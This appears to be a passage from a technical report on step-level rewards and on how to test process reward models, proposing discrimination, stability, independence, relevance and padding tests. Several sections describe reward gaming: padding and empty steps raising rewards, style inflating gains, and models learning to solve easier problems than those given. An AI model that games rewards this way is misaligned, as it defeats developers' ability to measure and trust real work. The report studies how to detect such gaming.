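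### When dense rewards seem to help

Dense rewards have the clearest advantage in long runs where only a few turns matter. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call the share of turns that affect the result the *decision density*, ρ. The other turns only add noise to whole-run credit, while perfect turn-level credit for them is zero. Under their assumptions, the signal-to-noise ratio with turn-level credit, divided by the ratio with whole-run credit, grows in proportion to

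1/√ρ

The advantage of turn-level credit is five times as large when one turn in 100 matters as when one in four does. The advantage is much smaller in long runs where most turns matter, and whole-run credit, which doesn't require estimating values, can remain competitive.

The formula fitted almost perfectly in a toy environment, where the difference in training speed also grew as decisive turns became rarer. Real gains should be smaller, because the formula assumes perfect value estimates, and the estimates have to be more accurate when decisive turns are rarer. The results from TRACE and PROVER are consistent with the theory, but neither study varied the share of decisive turns. There is therefore fairly good evidence that dense rewards help more when decisive turns are rare, but the size of the gain in real tasks is not well established.

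Dense rewards should also help when success is rare, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every run fails. Before training, TRACE's smaller model got 7.2% of BrowseComp-Plus questions right. If every training question were that hard, all eight runs in a group would fail on about 55% of them. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME and wrote 16 answers per question, so by the same calculation every answer would have been wrong in only about 7% of its groups. This may be one reason DeepSeek could train it without step rewards.

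TRACE can still learn from a group in which every run fails, because its step credit doesn't depend on the other runs. PROVER needs a successful run to start from, so it can't learn from such a group. Comparing runs only by outcome gives no signal when they all fail, but nobody has shown how much of TRACE's gain comes from solving this problem. Credit for progress towards an answer that the agent never reaches could also be misleading.

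Both situations require a reliable measure of progress. This requirement has the strongest support, because step rewards have repeatedly failed when the scorer was wrong. PROVER provides such a measure only where developers can restore the environment. TRACE needs a short answer known in advance. A coding task may have many correct solutions, each spread over several files, so the probability of one solution may be a poor measure of progress. Tao and colleagues suggest running the code to measure progress instead, but they have tested their method only on search.

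## How could a reward model be tested like a sports statistic?

Developers usually test a process reward model by checking whether it can find the wrong step in a solution or pick a correct solution out of several. Neither test measures how much a step contributed to the result. Sports analysts have other checks for a statistic, and most of them would also work on step scores.

### Finding the wrong step

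*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of the first kind. It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote to problems from school to olympiad level. Steps after the first wrong one don't count, because people can reasonably disagree about whether correct algebra on a wrong number is correct.

Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because no three experts agreed. The test therefore has fewer disputed cases than real training, where a scorer has to judge those too.

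The test gives each scorer the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still used the test in September 2026, and a Qwen reward model from early 2025 still had the best overall result in the paper's comparison.

The labels also show how little a right answer says about the steps. Among solutions with right answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to school-level problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest set. (Models from 2024 wrote these solutions, and stronger ones may make fewer such errors.)

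Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test which kinds of error scorers miss. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to include a particular flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a redundant step. This produced 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps. People scored 83.8, the best model 68.8, and random guessing 50.

Some models approved nearly every step, like a generous scorekeeper. One accepted about 95% of the correct steps but rejected only 13% of the wrong ones. On redundant steps, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 49.0, no better than guessing, while people scored 80.2. If training adds up the step scores from a model that can't recognise redundant steps, it will reward padding.

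### Picking the best answer

In a *best-of-N* test, a language model writes N solutions to each problem and the reward model picks one. The score is how often the chosen answer is right. Zhang and colleagues from the Qwen team ran this test, with eight solutions per problem, on the reward models they had trained on different kinds of step label.

| Source of step labels | Best of eight, average accuracy | ProcessBench |
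|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the models in opposite order. But the best-of-eight scores differ by only one point, and choosing the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, scored 66.2. So the table is weak evidence that rollout labels are better for choosing answers, and fairly good evidence that best-of-eight barely distinguishes between these reward models.

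One reason is that a flawed solution with a right answer counts as a success. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions to its hardest problems. A model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels found the error in 1.2% of them, while the model trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. The reward model that the Qwen team released, trained on labels where rollouts and a judge agreed, found it in 56.0%.

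Developers who choose reward models by best-of-N may also end up with models that mostly check the answer. Four open reward models gave the lowest score in a solution to its last step more than 40% of the time. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these models behaved partly like outcome reward models.

The method of combining scores also matters. Each rollout score estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times. If three steps each score 0.8, the product is 0.51, although the estimated chance of success is still 0.8. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score works better for models trained on rollouts, while the product or the lowest score works better for models trained on judgements of correctness.

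Song and colleagues also scored seven reward models on both best-of-eight and their own test, and found a rank correlation of −0.05 between the two. They take this as a sign that the reward models can choose right answers without recognising bad steps. That may be true, but the models' best-of-eight averages had a standard deviation of only 0.81 points. With so few models scoring so close together, the correlation would probably have been near zero even if the two abilities were related.

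### What a score claims

A step's score can be wrong only if it has a definite meaning. Zhang's 2026 survey of credit assignment therefore proposes that researchers fill in a claim card, the *CA-ID Card*, for every kind of credit they report. The card has six fields, which here describe the credit of 0.375 for the shortcut in the rectangle problem.

| Field | Entry for the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | The third step, compared with the steps the model usually writes there |
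| State | The question and the first two steps |
| Source of the comparison | Actual reruns, started by feeding the text back in |
| What happens afterwards | The same model finishes, and a checker looks for √58 |
| Support and uncertainty | Eight rollouts from each state, so a standard error of at least 0.17 |
| Use in training | Added to the advantage of every token in the step |

The card also includes what result would refute the claim, such as credit with the wrong sign. Zhang ranks the evidence in four tiers, which from strongest to weakest are reruns of a restored state, logs with explicit causal assumptions, simulated alternatives, and predictions by a reward model or judge. A score from the lowest tier may still be useful in training, but its developer shouldn't describe it as a measured effect. Zhang acknowledges that independent authors and reviewers haven't yet tried the card.

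The uncertainty field requires repeated measurements. When Matteson repeated the measurements exactly in six set-ups, the repeats disagreed with the original estimates about whether a token's credit was positive, zero or negative in 9% to 23% of cases, excluding tokens that had no measured effect in any run. Using more continuations per token didn't reliably reduce the disagreement. The set-up with 16 had the highest rate, 23%, though it covered only ten problems. Matteson recommends reporting this disagreement rate, called the *replica floor*, with any such measurement, and Zhang's survey now includes the same recommendation.

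The credit can still be inaccurate when the floor is zero. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes the disagreement between runs, but runs with the same seeds also reproduce the same lucky continuations. A researcher has to repeat the measurement with new seeds to find out how much the credit depends on luck.

### Do steps differ by more than noise?

This report proposes the five tests below. The first three adapt the measures that Franks and colleagues calculate for players, replacing players with steps. The fourth checks whether the scores matter for success, and the fifth checks for padding. Researchers have run parts of these tests, but apparently nobody has run the whole set on one reward model.

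The first test measures discrimination, the share of the differences between steps that is real. Suppose the true effects of steps on the chance of success have a standard deviation of 0.10. Each credit is the difference between two estimated values, both near 0.5, and each estimate comes from eight rollouts. The variance of the noise is then 0.25/8 + 0.25/8 = 0.0625, and

discrimination = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.0625) = 0.14

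So 86% of the variation in the measured credits is chance. With 64 rollouts per state, discrimination is 0.56.

Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed before a step and six of eight succeed after it. The measured credit for the step is +0.25. The average credit over all steps is zero, so shrinking the measurement toward that average gives a best estimate of 0.14 × 0.25, or about +0.03.

| Rollouts per state | Standard deviation of the noise | Discrimination | Best estimate for a measured +0.25 |
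|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.14 | +0.03 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 0.56 | +0.14 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) warns that rollouts from the same starting point are correlated in practice, in which case extra rollouts help less than this.

The simple formula also assumes that effects follow a bell curve, which is doubtful, since most steps change almost nothing and a few change a lot. If 5% of steps had an effect of +0.45 or −0.45 and the rest had none, the standard deviation would still be 0.10. With the same noise, the right credit for a measured jump of +0.75 would be about +0.24, but the simple formula would give only +0.10. A developer should therefore check the distribution of effects before shrinking any measurements.

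A developer can estimate discrimination without knowing the true effects by measuring every step's credit twice, using different seeds each time. The correlation between the two sets of credits is the discrimination of one set. The formula for averaging several seasons then predicts the discrimination with more rollouts. A discrimination of 0.138 with eight rollouts would rise to 8 × 0.138 / (1 + 7 × 0.138) = 0.56 with 64.

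To test a trained reward model's discrimination, the developer should redraw the training problems at random, run new rollouts for the labels, train a second reward model and compare the two. Scoring the same steps twice with one model would suggest near-perfect discrimination even if the scores were meaningless, because the model gives the same text practically the same score every time. For a judge that samples its verdicts, scoring the same steps again is enough.

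Matteson's repeated batches seem to be the closest anyone has come to this test. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) starts from the same problem, that repeating the rollouts could give a different count of successes. It trains on the count (say, six out of eight) instead of treating 0.75 as the true value. A reward model may also reduce the noise by itself, because it learns from many similar steps, or it may memorise the noise in its labels.

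### Does a step keep its score?

If a statistic measures a player's skill, it should stay about the same when he is traded. A developer can test a step's credit in a similar way by keeping the text fixed and estimating the credit again with a later checkpoint of the model in training, or with a different model finishing the solution.

Comparing credits across checkpoints requires correcting for noise first. Suppose the true credits under two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.6. With eight rollouts per state, the expected correlation between the measured credits is only 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.08, which would look like complete instability. With 64 rollouts, it is 0.34.

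Even after that correction, a fall in credit doesn't prove the scorer wrong. The table shows an invented step that contains a clever substitution.

| Model that finishes the solution | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| Stronger | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.08 |

Both credits are right. The stronger model would usually have solved the problem without the substitution, so the step helped it less. Similarly, a basketball player's assists may fall after a trade because his new teammates shoot worse, even though he passes as well as before. A reward model that still gave the step +0.50 would be stable, but it would overstate how much the step helped the stronger model.

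The test should therefore compare the change in the score with the change in the measured credit. If the score is meant to measure the step's contribution, the two should change together. If it is meant to indicate whether the step is correct, it should stay the same, since the substitution is equally correct whoever finishes the solution. The claim card shows which result to expect.

Researchers have already run parts of this test. Park and colleagues found that one reward model overestimated some language models' chances of success much more than others'. *SCAN* compares the label errors that result when two different models finish solutions. Li and Li tested their reward model on solutions by several language models. For Llama-3-70B, it raised best-of-N accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 39.8% to 51.4%. These results show that the reward model can choose better answers from different language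 models, but they don't show that any step's score stays the same.

Testing a scorer on new problems is harder, because the same step won't appear in them. A developer can instead compare kinds of step, such as restatements and checks, or see whether the scorer stays accurate. The Qwen study's results on the four parts of ProcessBench can be used to check accuracy in this way.

| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
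|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The reward model trained on rollouts was better on easy problems and much worse on hard ones. On OlympiadBench it classified only 41.3% of sound solutions as sound. The labels may explain this, because the model that completes the solution to a very hard problem often fails even after a correct step, and that step can then be labelled as wrong.

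### What remains after the obvious explanations?

The third test measures independence. The developer records each step's length, its position in the solution, some features of its style, and the language model's confidence when it wrote the step, then uses a regression to find how much of the variation in the scores these explain. If they explain 70%, the score's independence is 0.30.

Low independence isn't always a fault, since a confident step may be more likely to help. So the developer should also check whether the score predicts the measured credit better than the simple features do. Suppose the measured credit has a correlation of 0.40 with the score and 0.35 with length, and the score and length have a correlation of 0.80. The score alone explains 16% of the variation in credit, but adding it to a regression that already includes length explains only another 4 percentage points.

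Franks and colleagues refine this test with an independence curve. They start with all the other metrics and remove them one at a time, each time dropping the one whose removal raises independence the most. For step scores, the curve would show whether the reward model mainly repeats one other metric, such as the step's position. Given the Qwen team's finding about last steps, the other metrics should include whether the step contains the final answer.

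Nobody seems to have run the full regression, but researchers have tested several features separately. Song and colleagues found that some reward models are better at detecting errors that come later in the solution, while general language models used as judges show no such pattern. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording solutions had little effect. When they paired solutions with unrelated questions, one Skywork model's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly stayed high.

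Qwen's result is defensible if the score only measures whether the steps are correct, because a sound solution to a different problem contains no wrong steps. The score is dangerous as a training reward, because models have learned to solve an easier problem than the one they were given.

### Does the score matter for success?

Testing relevance takes two experiments. In the first, the developer picks one high-scoring step from each of 200 problems and restores the state just before it. From there, the language model continues eight times with the original step and eight times with a new step it writes as a replacement. The developer does the same with 200 low-scoring steps. If the scores are relevant, replacing the high-scoring steps should harm the results more than replacing the low-scoring ones.

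Measuring the average effect takes far fewer rollouts than measuring each step separately. The difference between two groups of eight rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.27, counting both noise and real differences between steps. The average over 200 steps has a standard error of 0.27/√200, or about 0.02, so an average effect of 0.10 would be easy to detect. Estimating one step's credit that precisely would take well over 1,000 rollouts from each state. The developer must choose the steps by their scores alone, before seeing any rollouts, or steps with lucky rollouts will get into the high-scoring group.

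Kazemnejad and colleagues ran a similar test on PPO's critic. They checked whether it could pick the best of five possible next steps, and for most of training it barely could. This test would be easy to repeat with process reward models.

A weaker test is whether scores predict the final result. *RLAnything* (2026) checks this for agents, and also compares the scores with the majority vote of eight judgements by a stronger model. But a score can predict success just because it is higher on easy tasks, and the stronger model may make the same mistakes as the reward model.

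The second experiment is to train on the scores. Many researchers have done this, with mixed results. In one success, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained data-analysis agents with step rewards and reached 78.7% on one test and 64.8% on another, beating training with outcome rewards alone. When trained only on outcome rewards, the model made much less varied choices after 200 updates and its reward stopped rising. Step rewards lessened both problems.

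That makes it hard to say why the step rewards helped. They may have credited the right steps or only kept the model exploring. The proposal therefore includes a nonstandard control, in which the developer shuffles each run's scores among its steps before training. The run's total and the spread of its scores stay the same, but the credit goes to the wrong steps. If the model trained on shuffled scores does just as well, crediting the right steps wasn't the reason for the gain.

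*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measured progress faithfully. A well-calibrated reward also may not produce a better policy, because it can be too noisy or expensive to train on. So checking the reward's accuracy can't replace training a policy on it, or vice versa. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) comes close to doing both. It tests its step rewards against human labels of the key good and bad actions in desktop tasks, then trains with them and compares the results with outcome-only GRPO.

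Benchmarks can't yet replace the training experiment. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with how well PPO worked when it trained on those models. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. These figures seem to come from only about six models, so the differences between the benchmarks could easily be chance. The reward models also score whole answers rather than single actions.

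### Can the total rise without better work?

In the padding test, the developer takes a finished solution and splits a step in two without changing a word, merges two steps, or inserts an empty one such as "Let us continue." None of these changes should alter the total reward by much. The test has to calculate the total exactly as training does, because padding can raise the total under some formulas but not others, even when the step scores are the same.

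Whether a change in reward is large depends on how much rewards vary among answers to the same question. Suppose the rewards in a GRPO group have a standard deviation of 0.05 and an empty step adds 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that into an extra 0.4 of advantage, which is easily enough for training to reinforce empty steps. An empty step should therefore change the reward by much less than the group's standard deviation.

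ProcessBench can't reveal this problem because it used a language model to redivide every solution into steps of similar size. This made the experts' work more consistent but removed the variation that the padding test needs. PRMBench includes redundant steps, but it tests whether the scorer recognises them, which may not be necessary. If the reward is the change in estimated value, the estimate only has to stay the same after an empty step.

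Tiwari and colleagues ran part of the test when they added and removed redundant wording, which had little effect on the reward. They used the last or the lowest step score, so the result doesn't show how redundant wording would affect a sum of step scores. In their later experiment, style still accounted for much of one model's gain in reward after training, which shows that testing on ordinary solutions has limits. Researchers should therefore repeat the padding and independence tests during training, on solutions the model writes as it is being trained to raise its score.

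### What the tests would cost

The padding and independence tests take little compute because they mostly need the reward model to score existing text. The rollout tests take more, but still little compared with training. To estimate discrimination, a developer could take one step from each of 2,000 problems and run two sets of eight rollouts before the step and two after it, or 64,000 rollouts in all. The expected correlation of 0.14 would then have a standard error of about 0.02. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, roughly 80 times as many, and each rollout is only part of an answer. Matteson's experiments, which used small models and easy problems, cost less than $10 in total.

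Testing agents takes much more compute. If a full run takes 131,000 tokens and the average rollout covers half a run, 64,000 rollouts need about four billion tokens, and the developer also has to restore the environment 64,000 times. The replacement experiment is a better place to start, because it needs only 6,400 continuations for both groups of steps.

Training comparisons take the most compute. Suppose results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of two points. With three runs of each method, the recommended minimum in Zhang's checklist, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.6 points. Reducing that to one point takes eight runs of each method. The shuffled control adds another eight runs.

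It is safer to set a minimum result for each test, and compare labelling time only among the reward models that reach it, than to combine quality and labelling time in one number. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) divides a reward model's benchmark result by the time it took to label the training data, and compares the ratio with that of another method. This can be useful when two methods are about equally good. But random labels take almost no time to produce, and guessing scores 50 on PRMBench, so a worthless reward model could have the highest ratio.
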